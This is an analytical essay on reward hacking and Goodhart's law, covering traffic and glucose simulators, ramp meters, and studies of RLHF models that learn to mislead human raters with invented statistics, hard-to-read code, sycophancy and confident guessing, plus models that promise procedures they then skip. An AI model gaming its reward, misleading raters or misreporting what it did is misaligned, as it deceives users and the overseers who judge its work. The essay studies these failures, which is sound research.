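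The glucose policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy is the patient's health risk, and the true reward is the expected cost of treatment for someone who struggles to afford it. Larger models lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and the total cost went up. Pan and colleagues price an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Lower risk does reduce hospital bills, which are part of the total, but the extra insulin cost more than this saved. Many people would also say that the proxy is a better goal here than the true reward.

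### Is the stopped car a causal failure?

At first sight, this is a case of causal Goodhart. The policy stops a car, which lets the highway drivers go faster and raises the average speed, the proxy being rewarded. This shortens the highway drivers' trips a little but lengthens the trips on the ramp by much more, so the average trip does not get shorter.

The distinction between selecting and intervening supports the same conclusion. A search of ordinary traffic recordings for the moments with the highest average speed would be very unlikely to find a driver who had parked on the on-ramp permanently. The failure appears only when something can create that situation.

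But a correlation can break only if it existed to begin with. To check this, Pan and colleagues ran policies 30 times and correlated the proxy with the true reward, once for a version saved in the first 1 per cent of training and once for the version with the highest proxy reward. In most cases the correlation was clearly positive, even where the true reward later fell. It was negative only in the merge task with speed in place of commute time. If high speed already went with low true reward near the start of training, then there was no useful correlation to break, and the policy was optimising a bad objective.

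In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found the opposite in the same simulator. They trained a policy to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model and recorded both rewards as it drove. Higher average speeds were clearly correlated with shorter commutes.

These results are compatible, because a policy in the first 1 per cent of training has barely learned to drive, while the imitation policy drives much as people do. Pan and colleagues also compared whole runs, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues compared individual moments. The correlation under human-like driving seems more relevant, because a designer who picks speed as a proxy will have ordinary traffic in mind. That correlation may still overstate how well speed tracks commute time. If the two rewards share their acceleration and headway terms, those terms would make the rewards correlate to some extent regardless of how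 speed relates to commute time.

### How far the correlation holds

Laidlaw and colleagues build their definition of reward hacking on this kind of correlation. They start from a base policy, such as human-like driving. A reward counts as a proxy only if its correlation with the true reward, r, is above zero across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π that optimises the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy:

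J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where J(π, R) is the average true reward that π earns, with later rewards counting for less. The correlation requirement excludes rewards that nobody would call proxies, such as the goal with a minus sign in front. The comparison with the base policy sets a threshold for failure, although a rather low one. A chatbot that became slightly more accurate and vastly more confident would not be reward hacking on this definition, even if almost all of the rise in its score came from its tone.

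The stopped cars fall far below the threshold. The human-like policy scored −2.28 thousand, while a policy that optimised average speed without restraint scored −57.38 thousand, about 25 times worse.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained policies on the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy:

J(π, R̃) − λ √χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

Here R̃ is the proxy, and μ is how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The χ² term measures how much μ differs between the two policies, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Their theory calls for a larger λ when the proxy correlates less well with the goal. They also tried several variants of the penalty. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs. Its last column gives the best variant's improvement as a share of the improvement from training on the true reward.

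| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, best penalty | Trained on true reward | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 | 21% |

With the penalty, rewarding speed produced most of the benefit of rewarding commute time directly. This is evidence against the view that speed merely accompanies short commutes. The penalised policy still changed the traffic to raise speed, and the true reward rose too. If speed merely accompanied short commutes, raising it gently would not have raised the true reward.

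The glucose experiment reverses the roles in Pan and colleagues' version, making patient health the true reward and cost the proxy. Rewarding health in their version made treatment too expensive, and rewarding low cost without a penalty also failed badly, because the treatment became unhealthy. The penalty again recovered most of the possible gain, but it recovered only about a fifth in the COVID task, where the proxy omits one of the costs in the true reward. Three environments are too few to establish a pattern, but it would make sense if a proxy that swaps one feature for another were still useful within familiar behaviour, while a proxy that omits a feature gave no guidance about it anywhere.

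The change from failure to success was abrupt. With one form of the penalty, a coefficient of 0.00001 left the median traffic score at about −54 thousand. Doubling the coefficient raised the median to −1.35 thousand, but the five runs varied so widely that at least one must still have failed badly. Doubling it again raised the median to −1.15 thousand, with hardly any variation between runs. Pan and colleagues had found a similarly abrupt change when they varied the size of the model.

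Laidlaw and colleagues explain the failure as extremal, though they don't use that word. Optimising the proxy takes the policy into situations that human drivers hardly ever create, and the correlation breaks down there. The success of the penalty fits this explanation, but it would also fit a causal one, because a penalty on unusual behaviour discourages parking on the ramp whatever the reason parking is harmful. The improvement itself is better evidence for the extremal explanation, because it suggests that speed and commute time respond to the same actions near ordinary driving and stop doing so only further from it.

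There are two reasons for caution about these numbers. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which a real designer could not do. The paper also examined the network that estimates how unusual the policy's behaviour is. In the traffic task, the network's error stayed near 1.4, the level expected from guessing, and the resulting policy still entered situations that the base policy never reached. The penalty evidently helped, but it may have been a much cruder measure of unfamiliarity than the formula suggests. The paper's own method trains the network more thoroughly and optimises for the worst reward that would still correlate with the proxy, which improves worst-case results.

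Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to correct the reward. They compared runs of the speed-maximising policy with runs of a human-like one, recorded which run in each pair was better, and used these judgements to train a correction to add to the proxy. The correction mostly lowers the reward in situations where the proxy was too high. In the traffic task, training for longer on the repaired reward gave the same or better results, so the policy did not find another way to exploit it. The judgements were generated from the true reward with some simulated noise, so the experiment doesn't show how well real people would spot the problem.

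### When the goal is throughput

Speed fails differently if the goal is the number of vehicles that get through. Density affects speed, because drivers slow down when the road fills up. The traffic engineer Bruce Greenshields proposed a simple straight-line model of this in the 1930s. Take a road where cars travel at 100 km/h when it is nearly empty and come to a standstill at 80 vehicles per kilometre. If k is density and v is speed, then

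v = 100 × (1 − k/80)

flow = k × v = 0.8 × v × (100 − v)

| Density (vehicles/km) | Speed (km/h) | Flow (vehicles/hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25 | 1,500 |
| 40 | 50 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 75 | 1,500 |
| 4 | 95 | 380 |

Suppose a city rewards a controller for average speed, and the controller can hold cars back before they reach the road. At a density of 60 the road is congested. Thinning the traffic to 40 doubles the speed and raises the flow by a third, which is what the city wanted. But the controller gets more reward if it keeps thinning the traffic, and at a density of 20 the flow has fallen back to its original level. At a density of 4 the cars travel at 95 km/h, but the road carries less than a fifth of the traffic it could.

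The controller affects speed only by changing density, which also affects flow, so it intervenes on a shared cause. This intervention helps as long as the density is above 40. It does harm only once the relation between speed and flow reverses, which makes the failure extremal. The failure would occur even without an intervention. If the city searched its records for the hours with the highest speeds, it would find the middle of the night, when hardly anyone is driving.

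A designer could easily miss the reversal. In this model, the correlation between speed and flow is about 0.97 if the records cover only rush hours, with densities spread evenly between 40 and 80, but it is zero if densities are spread evenly from 0 to 80.

### The Minnesota ramp-meter shutdown

Real roads have controllers that hold cars back, such as ramp meters, which are traffic lights on on-ramps that space out the cars joining a freeway. In 2000 Minnesota switched off the meters around Minneapolis and St Paul to find out what effect they had. There were 430 of them, according to the *Twin Cities Metro Area Ramp Meter Study*. Cambridge Systematics' *Twin Cities Ramp Meter Evaluation* used five weeks of data from before the shutdown began on 16 October and five weeks from during it.

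Without the meters, average freeway speed on the routes studied fell 14 per cent, from 53.5 to 46.1 miles per hour. The number of vehicles in the peak period fell 9 per cent, and freeway trips took 22 per cent longer. On average, speed and throughput fell together, as the model predicts for a congested road. Crashes rose 26 per cent after adjusting for the time of year, so some of the lost capacity may have come from crashes rather than density.

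On individual routes, the change in speed was a poor guide to the change in traffic volume. On northbound I-494 in the afternoon, speed fell by 12 per cent but volume did not change, perhaps because everyone who wanted to travel got through either way. On northbound I-35W in the morning, volume fell by 9 per cent but speed fell by only 4 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. Across the eight combinations of route and direction that Cambridge Systematics report, the correlation between the percentage changes in speed and volume is only about 0.1, though with eight cases this is a very rough figure.

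The shutdown tests only part of the speed-flow curve, because Minnesota had never metered its ramps so strictly that the freeways emptied. It is better evidence on commute time, because the meters raised freeway speed by making people wait on the ramps, a mild version of what the larger policies did in the simulator. In an average peak period on one of these routes, the meters saved drivers about 590 hours on the freeway but added about 516 hours of waiting on the ramps. The net saving was roughly 73 hours, so an official who looked only at the freeway would have overstated the benefit by a factor of about eight.

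*Travel Time Variability After A Shock*, which analysed the same shutdown, found that metering helped long trips more than short ones. A driver who travels only a few kilometres has little time on the freeway to make up for the wait at the meter.

Minnesota later brought the meters back for only four hours a day and let cars through faster. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Mn/DOT Ramp Meter Evaluation* (2002), freeway speeds on the test routes were 5 to 10 per cent lower in 2001 than in 2000, and travel times there were 5 to 10 per cent longer. A controller rewarded for freeway speed would have received less reward after this change. But the share of commuters who wanted the meters gone fell from 21 to about 14 per cent, which the Department attributes to the shorter waits.

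## Does rewarding confident wording produce answers that only sound right?

The traffic policies raised average speed by stopping cars on the ramp. A chatbot rewarded for human approval could similarly learn to sound certain without being right more often. This requires that judges score answers higher for sounding confident, that training on their scores makes answers more confident, and that confidence grows more than accuracy. Any of these could be false while the others are true. For example, judges might favor confident wording but training might not increase it, or a model might become more confident and more accurate together.

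Confident answers may tend to win because they are more often right, so a correlation between confidence and winning doesn't show that judges reward confident wording. Causal Goodhart requires that the wording itself raises the reward and that training on this reward fails to improve correctness.

### What judges prefer

Findings about ordinary users come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' replies and pick the better one. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, analysed 10,000 of its conversations. An AI annotator marked which reply in each pair was more confident, more verbose and so on, and the researchers compared these marks with the visitors' choices. They summarise the match as

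strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one reply shows the trait more than the other. κ measures how far trait and choice agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose the replies differ in confidence in half of all pairs, and visitors choose the more confident one in 60 per cent of those pairs. Then κ is 0.2, and the strength, which is relevance times κ, is 0.1.

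The strength was 0.10 for confident statements, 0.16 for verbosity and 0.11 for factual correctness, while replies that admitted more uncertainty tended to lose (−0.05). So confidence predicted approval about as well as correctness did, at least as an AI annotator judged correctness. Findeis and colleagues point out that these are correlations. Stronger models may write replies that are both more confident and more often correct, and visitors may be responding to the correctness.

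Their analysis of another dataset, in which several kinds of judge rated the same replies, suggests that less expert judges give more weight to length. The strength for verbosity was 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert ratings, 0.37 in both sets of non-expert ratings, and 0.38 in GPT-4 Turbo's ratings.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came closer to an experiment. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions that changed the tone of their answers. One told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", and another told it to sound cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and the researchers carefully checked a subset of 300 themselves to estimate the true number of errors. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and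 fewer in cautious ones.

Crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without any instruction about tone. The researchers' own count found fewer errors in the cautious answers, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

This is good evidence that tone affects how correct an answer seems. The instruction also changed other things, such as length, so it did not isolate tone completely, and the researchers who checked the answers knew what they were looking for. Rewards usually come from overall preferences, though, and the evidence that tone affects those is weaker. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues say they cannot tell whether assertive answers seem better or better answers seem more assertive. They also found that factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than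 refusals to answer did. Raters who overlook errors in assertive text, and don't mind errors much anyway, will do little to discourage confident mistakes.

One can isolate the effect of a feature by scoring a minimal pair, two texts that differ only in that feature. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, used this method to study the phrase "rather than", which has become about seven times as frequent in papers on natural language processing (NLP) since 2019. They took 424 sentences containing the phrase and made two more versions of each, one without the clause it introduced and one with that clause replaced by a neutral one of about the same length. Four open reward models then scored all three versions.

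Every reward model gave the original a higher average score than the shortened version. The neutral clause alone produced 54 to 70 per cent of this gain, so most of the apparent reward for "rather than" was a reward for more text. The original still scored higher than the neutral version in 67 to 71 per cent of sentences, so changing the clause changed the reward even with length held fixed. But the neutral clause also differed in content, so the models may have rewarded what the original clause said and not its form. All four models also belong to one family.

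The phrase "rather than" can't stand in for confident wording, because Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that it appeals to judges by sounding careful, which is nearly the opposite of sounding confident. An equivalent test for confidence would compare the scores of the same answer worded as "I think it was 1848" and as "it was certainly 1848", separately for right and wrong dates.

### What training amplifies

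Length was the first stylistic feature that researchers saw increase under training. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against a reward model built from human preferences. Answers became longer, and much of the measured improvement came from the extra length. When they replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone, they reproduced most of the improvement. They also used preferences to measure the improvement, so the result shows that length can satisfy the judges, but not whether the longer answers were any better. In one of their settings, which used upvotes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the answers became longer and worse, according to a summary in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). Developers have since built corrections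 for length into reward models.

Hosking and colleagues' only evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is a comparison between two models. Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They call this evidence preliminary, and the models also differ in size, data and much else.

A preference in the data does not always reach the trained model. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, published their preference data and copies of the model from each stage of training. In the preference data, responses containing "rather than" had 9 per cent higher odds of being preferred, after allowing for length. Zamaraeva and colleagues had each copy write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. For papers from 2026, the copy from before preference training used the phrase 0.44 times per thousand words, and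 the copy from just after used it 0.22 times. These counts come from a few dozen short papers, so the fall may well be chance, but there is no sign of a rise. Recent commercial models use the phrase much more often, and Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the cause is the preference data their developers keep private.

The most detailed comparison of what a reward favours with what training changes comes from a study of moral argument. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) wanted a model to make better moral judgements. No program can check a moral judgement, so they rewarded good arguments, on the premise that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well. In this report's terms, argument quality was the proxy and sound judgement was the goal.

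They used software to extract 156 dilemmas from classic novels and to check that the two duties in each conflicted. A small version of Google's Gemma 4 then wrote eight arguments per prompt, and the same model judged every pair in both orders. Arguments that won more comparisons earned higher rewards. On arguments written by people, the judge agreed with human ratings 78.5 per cent of the time when it gave a consistent verdict.

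The researchers measured 101 features of the arguments, from sentence structure to the frequency of "must". For each, they estimated how much the reward rose with the feature among arguments on the same prompt, and how much the feature changed between the first and second pass through the dilemmas. Features more strongly associated with reward tended to increase more, with a rank correlation of 0.61. Words of obligation such as "must" and "should" had the strongest association with reward. They became much more common as the model learned to give verdicts, while words that introduce reasons or qualifications, such as "because" and "though", became rarer.

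This regression shows only which features accompanied higher rewards within a group. The word "must" may not itself have raised the reward if arguments that used it were better in other ways. Some features, including bullet points, became more common even though they were associated with slightly lower rewards.

The judge preferred longer arguments, so the researchers penalised each argument for being longer than the others on the same prompt. This removed the advantage of length within each group, but the average argument still grew from 780 to 1,078 words. A penalty on relative length cannot stop all the arguments from growing together. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues think the growth was partly a by-product of the new style, whose favoured words tend to appear in longer arguments.

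### Does correctness follow?

The model became more decisive, but its moral judgements did not improve. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues asked it to pick the right moral for a fable from five options, and its accuracy fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. On ambiguous dilemmas, reordering the options changed its verdict in 6.6 per cent of cases, down from 14.3 per cent. It also gave far fewer indirect answers to people seeking advice, but accepted their framing slightly more often.

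The fall of three percentage points on the fables is unlikely to be chance variation between questions, but the researchers trained each version only once, so it could be chance variation between training runs. It also isn't clear that the new style caused the fall. In the main version, training adjusted only the visible answer, not the reasoning the model writes first. A second version, which trained both, recovered about two of the three points, though it adopted the style less strongly. Either the weaker style did less damage or training the reasoning helped directly.

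Wen and colleagues measured both correctness and human approval. In their main task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes, and once with a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments. In a second task, a different model wrote programs, and the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. People then judged whether outputs were correct, without knowing if they came from before or after training. They had three minutes for a question and ten for a program.

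| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | Wrong outputs judged correct, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, the judges ended up wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness, the models became more correct, and their remaining errors fooled people far less often. This comparison suggests that the problem came from the reward rather than the training procedure.

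A confident tone was at most part of what changed. The trained model invented more convincing statistics, picked out quotations that supported a wrong answer and kept its argument consistent. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Programs written after training were harder to read, and they passed the simple tests that the judges wrote. Unlike a reward for confidence, the programming reward measures the right thing over too small a domain, because passing two easy tests is part of passing all of them. Pan and colleagues would call this a scope error.

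### The failed replication

The question-answering result has not held up well. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that the model saw at most 482 tokens (word fragments) of each story, though the stories average about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that the excerpts contained too little information to answer the question in 86 to 88 per cent of the examples. The reward models saw none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model learned to answer with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question.

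They then repeated the experiment for the general reward model with the full story, a newer language model and a prompt to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In the original set-up, correctness had no causal effect on reward, because a reward model that has not seen the story cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. The model being trained could rarely find the right answer either, so it could raise its reward only by making its arguments sound better. Once Chandna and colleagues made it possible to raise reward by answering correctly, the model did so. This fits the view that an optimiser turns to the correlate when that is the easier way to raise its reward.

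Their explanation goes slightly beyond their results. They attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, but when they cut the stories again and kept the newer model and the prompt, accuracy stayed near chance instead of falling. They count this as the absence of reward hacking, which they define as reward going up while correctness goes down. Causal Goodhart doesn't require correctness to fall, because a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at chance has still raised the proxy without advancing the goal.

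Wen and colleagues replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. This defense has some merit, since many real raters cannot verify what they read. But the judges in their own study had three minutes with the story, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for.

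Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the repaired model's remaining errors were more convincing than before, which could happen even as accuracy rose. They also did little to re-examine the programming experiment. About 30 per cent of its problem descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. The programming result, which has the least to do with confident wording, is now the stronger half of the original evidence.

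### A reward that counts certainty words

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) rewarded confident wording directly. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it is 80 per cent confident. Sahoo trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on trivia questions in which the user proposes a wrong answer and asks the model to agree. Part of the reward depended on how many of eleven words and phrases, including "certainly", "definitely" and "no doubt", appeared in the reply. Each added about 0.09, up to a maximum of 0.5.

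The rest of the reward was for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Agreeing with the wrong answer earned 1 point, disagreeing lost 1, and anything else earned 0.2. The effect of rewarding certainty words can't be isolated, because no version of the model received the certainty reward alone and the two rewards overlap. Seven of the eleven certainty words, including "yes", "correct" and "exactly", are also on the list the program uses to detect agreement, so a single "yes" could earn a full point for sycophancy and 0.09 for certainty. By the published formula, a reply that began "The correct answer is" and then gave the right answer would also count as agreement if it contained no words from the disagreement list.

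The outcome measure could also miss a change in wording. Sahoo tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions and took their confidence from the probabilities they assigned to the letters A to D. A model could learn to write "definitely" in every reply without changing those probabilities. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.097 to 0.103, a difference that chance would produce about 38 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from 55.6 to 54.9 per cent, also well within chance. Qwen3-8B had resisted the planted answers before training, correcting the user in two of three sampled replies, so the training may have been too weak to have much effect. A null result from this design is weak evidence about confident wording in either direction.

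None of these studies demonstrates both halves of a causal failure for confident wording.

| Study | Feature | Does the feature raise the score? | Did training raise the feature? | Did the goal follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findeis and colleagues | Confident statements | Correlation only | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hosking and colleagues | Assertive tone | Effect on perceived errors, correlation with overall quality | Preliminary evidence | Not tested |
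| Zamaraeva and colleagues | "Rather than" | Yes, in minimal pairs | No sign of it in Tülu 3 | Not tested |
| De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues | Style of issuing verdicts | Correlation only | Yes | No, accuracy fell |
| Wen and colleagues | Persuasive but wrong output | Not isolated | Yes | No, but the question-answering result is in doubt |
| Sahoo | Certainty words | Yes, by design | Not measured | No clear change, and the reward favoured wrong answers |

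Different studies show that people overlook errors in assertive text and that training on approval can produce outputs that persuade without being right. Combining these findings is reasonable but indirect. Confident wording is likely one way this happens, but how much it contributes is unknown.

### Confident guessing without a reward for confidence

Overconfidence can also arise when the reward has nothing to do with style. Adam Kalai and colleagues explain how in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none. The model therefore maximizes its expected score by always guessing, even when p is 0.05. Kalai and colleagues found that most of the influential benchmarks they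 examined score answers this way.

They propose telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score from guessing is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a model with a 30 per cent chance of being right should decline to answer, because guessing would earn it −1.8 on average.

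Mehul Damani and colleagues tried a related idea in training in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their model states a probability q that its answer is right, and its reward is

C − (q − C)²

where C is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 30 per cent chance of being right, a model that reports 0.3 earns 0.09 on average, and one that reports 0.99 earns −0.39. Under a reward for correctness alone, both would earn 0.3, so the model has no reason to report its uncertainty honestly. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training on correctness made calibration worse, while their reward improved it without any loss of accuracy.

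This failure occurs because users want to know when the model is unsure, and the designer left that out of the reward. It differs from causal Goodhart because a lucky guess is a correct answer, so the model has not bypassed correctness. Removing all influence of style from the reward would not fix it.

The two explanations predict different wording. A grader who looks only at the answer gives the same credit to "it was 1848" and "I think it was 1848", so this kind of grading should lead a model to attempt more questions without making its answers sound firmer. If judges like confidence, the model should attempt more questions and also word its answers more firmly. The difference would be less clear if an automatic grader treated a hedged answer as no answer.

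Both explanations predict a high guessing rate, because people who rate answers dislike refusals and admissions of uncertainty too. If a model fails to answer 40 factual questions correctly, getting 24 wrong and declining the other 16, its guessing rate is 60 per cent.

We can't tell from that rate whether the model guesses because judges prefer confident answers or because the grading counts only right ones. The rate measures whether the model answered, not how firmly it worded the answer. A better test would be to train copies of one model on each kind of reward and compare how firmly they word their wrong answers.

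## Are these failures extremal or regressional instead?

Stopping cars on a ramp and inventing statistics to persuade a rater both raise a score without advancing the goal, so both look like causal Goodhart. Other researchers classify very similar failures as extremal or regressional Goodhart, and the label matters because it suggests a remedy. If a correlate fails only far from familiar behaviour, a designer can avoid the failure by keeping the system close to that behaviour, but if the system can bypass the goal anywhere, keeping it close only limits the damage.

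### Where other researchers draw the line

Krakovna and Kumar (2019), in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort failures by the stage of specification at which they arise. A designer has an ideal objective, picks a formalism for it, writes a reward in that formalism and then runs code that computes the reward. If even the best reward the formalism allows differs from the ideal, the failure is regressional. If the designer writes a worse reward than the formalism allows, the failure is extremal. They reserve causal Goodhart for tampering, where the agent exploits a flaw in the implementation. For example, an agent might overwrite its reward function so that it rewards collecting rocks when the designer wanted diamonds.

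The reward was badly written because it used speed instead of commute time, but the simulator computed it correctly, so under this scheme the stopped cars are an extremal failure. Krakovna and Kumar's example is a boat in a racing game that gets more reward by circling and hitting the same reward blocks than by following the course. Following the course is only a local maximum of the reward, and the agent finds the global maximum in a region the designer hadn't considered.

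Confident wording is harder to classify. Krakovna and Kumar draw tampering as U* → U ← W, where U* is the goal, U is the proxy and W is something else that affects the proxy. Correctness (U*), approval (U) and wording (W) fit this diagram exactly. Krakovna and Kumar also list human feedback data among the things an agent might tamper with. But a chatbot that words its answers firmly isn't exploiting a bug. One could call approval a badly designed proxy, which makes the failure extremal, or say that the chatbot manipulates the people doing the measuring, which makes it causal.

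It is hard to choose between "extremal" and "causal" because the first describes where the optimiser ended up and the second describes how it raised the proxy. Both labels fit the boat, which ended up in an unfamiliar region by a route that skips the finish line. Krakovna and Kumar also have doubts about the boundaries they draw between types of failure. They note, for example, that a poor choice of formalism could produce extremal failures as well as regressional ones.

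*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. A regressional failure occurs within the range where proxy and goal are known to correlate, and an extremal one occurs outside it.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) classifies as regressional a failure that looks much more like a bypass. Shin gave six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, instructions about how to do a task, such as opening each file individually. Under default conditions no model followed the procedure in any of 60 sessions, although Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to it in all ten of its sessions. Shin's explanation is that the reward in training depends on the text of a reply, and the actions behind it are never observed. In regressional Goodhart the proxy is the goal plus noise, but here a promise to read every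 file earns the reward whether or not the model reads them. When Shin removed the tools that made the shortcut possible, compliance rose from 0 to 75 per cent. That fits the bypass explanation, though compliance might have risen whatever the origin of the habit, because the models had fewer ways left to do the task.

Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two of the types. In their causal example, length merely accompanies informativeness. In their extremal example, longer answers are better throughout the reward model's training data, so the model learns that longer is always better, and the relation fails only at lengths the data did not cover. Lengthening some ordinary answers could distinguish the two. Quality should rise at first if longer answers are better because they have room for more detail, but it shouldn't rise at all if length only accompanies informativeness.

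### The gold-model experiment

Gao and colleagues also measured how far one can optimise against a reward model before the true objective suffers. Having people judge enough replies would have cost too much, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

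They optimised with best-of-n, which draws n replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the optimised model had moved from the original. It is zero when the two models give every reply the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities differ more. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for a thousand draws and 10.0 for 60,000.

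Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the original model's gold score to zero. These curves fitted the gold scores:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The values of α and β depend on the method, the size of the proxy and its training data. Under both methods the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with up to 1,000 draws and then confirmed it with up to 60,000, so it also held for data they had not seen when they chose it.

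Under these formulas, the gold score for best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies have a smaller β, so the gold score starts to fall only after more optimisation.

Gao and colleagues interpret the curves largely by elimination. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent normal noise, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. They therefore attribute the part of the shortfall captured by α to regressional Goodhart, and they expect causal failures to look much the same. Such noise would not make the gold score fall, and they consider their models too weak for adversarial strategies, so they attribute the β term, which produces the fall, mainly to extremal Goodhart. On this reading, optimisation produces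 replies unlike those the proxy was trained on, and larger proxies score such replies more accurately.

This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it. A test would have to change one feature of a reply and measure how the two scores change. A learned proxy probably also has many small errors of different kinds, so the result is weak evidence about any single wrong feature. The set-up also cannot detect the failure that confident wording might cause. If people like confident wording, the gold model has presumably learned to reward it, and would therefore score a confident wrong answer as a good one. Gao and colleagues give this gap between labels and what people actually want as their main limitation.

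A newer experiment lends some support to a regressional account of the gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They liken reward optimisation to picking the best of many normally distributed quantities using noisy comparisons. In their theory, the gain in true reward grows with the square root of the KL divergence until it reaches a ceiling, which itself grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the theory's simplest form, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 40 per cent. The best gold scores closely followed the predicted growth of the ceiling, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. The ceiling explains why optimisation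 eventually stops helping, but not why the gold score then falls.

### Why would the goal get worse?

A serious objection to causal explanations of a fall in the goal is that setting a correlate by hand leaves the goal where it was. In the earlier example with do(M = 2), expected G stayed at zero however high M went, and in the two-action model the goal ended at 1 whether the designer rewarded the goal or the proxy. A purely causal failure should therefore produce no change in the goal, but the stopped cars made commutes much longer, and the gold scores fell.

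The action may have side effects, such as delaying the people in the parked cars. Because speed is a correlate, raising it need not help commuters, but we can't tell from this alone whether the action that raises it will help them, hurt them or make no difference.

Krakovna and Kumar count side effects as extremal. In their example, the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent breaks a vase, so many outcomes earn the maximum reward, and most of them are worse than the designer's ideal. A side effect is also compatible with causal Goodhart, because the proxy still rises by a route that bypasses the goal.

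The goal can also fall because the proxy and the goal compete for the same effort. The earlier two-action model ruled this out, since effort on wording took nothing away from content. Suppose instead that the total is fixed:

c² + w² = 1

The goal is still G = c, and the proxy is still M = c + 3w. A system that starts with an even split has c = w = 0.71 and M = 2.83. The proxy is highest when w is three times c, so the system moves to c = 0.32 and w = 0.95. M rises by only 12 per cent, to 3.16, while the goal falls by 55 per cent.

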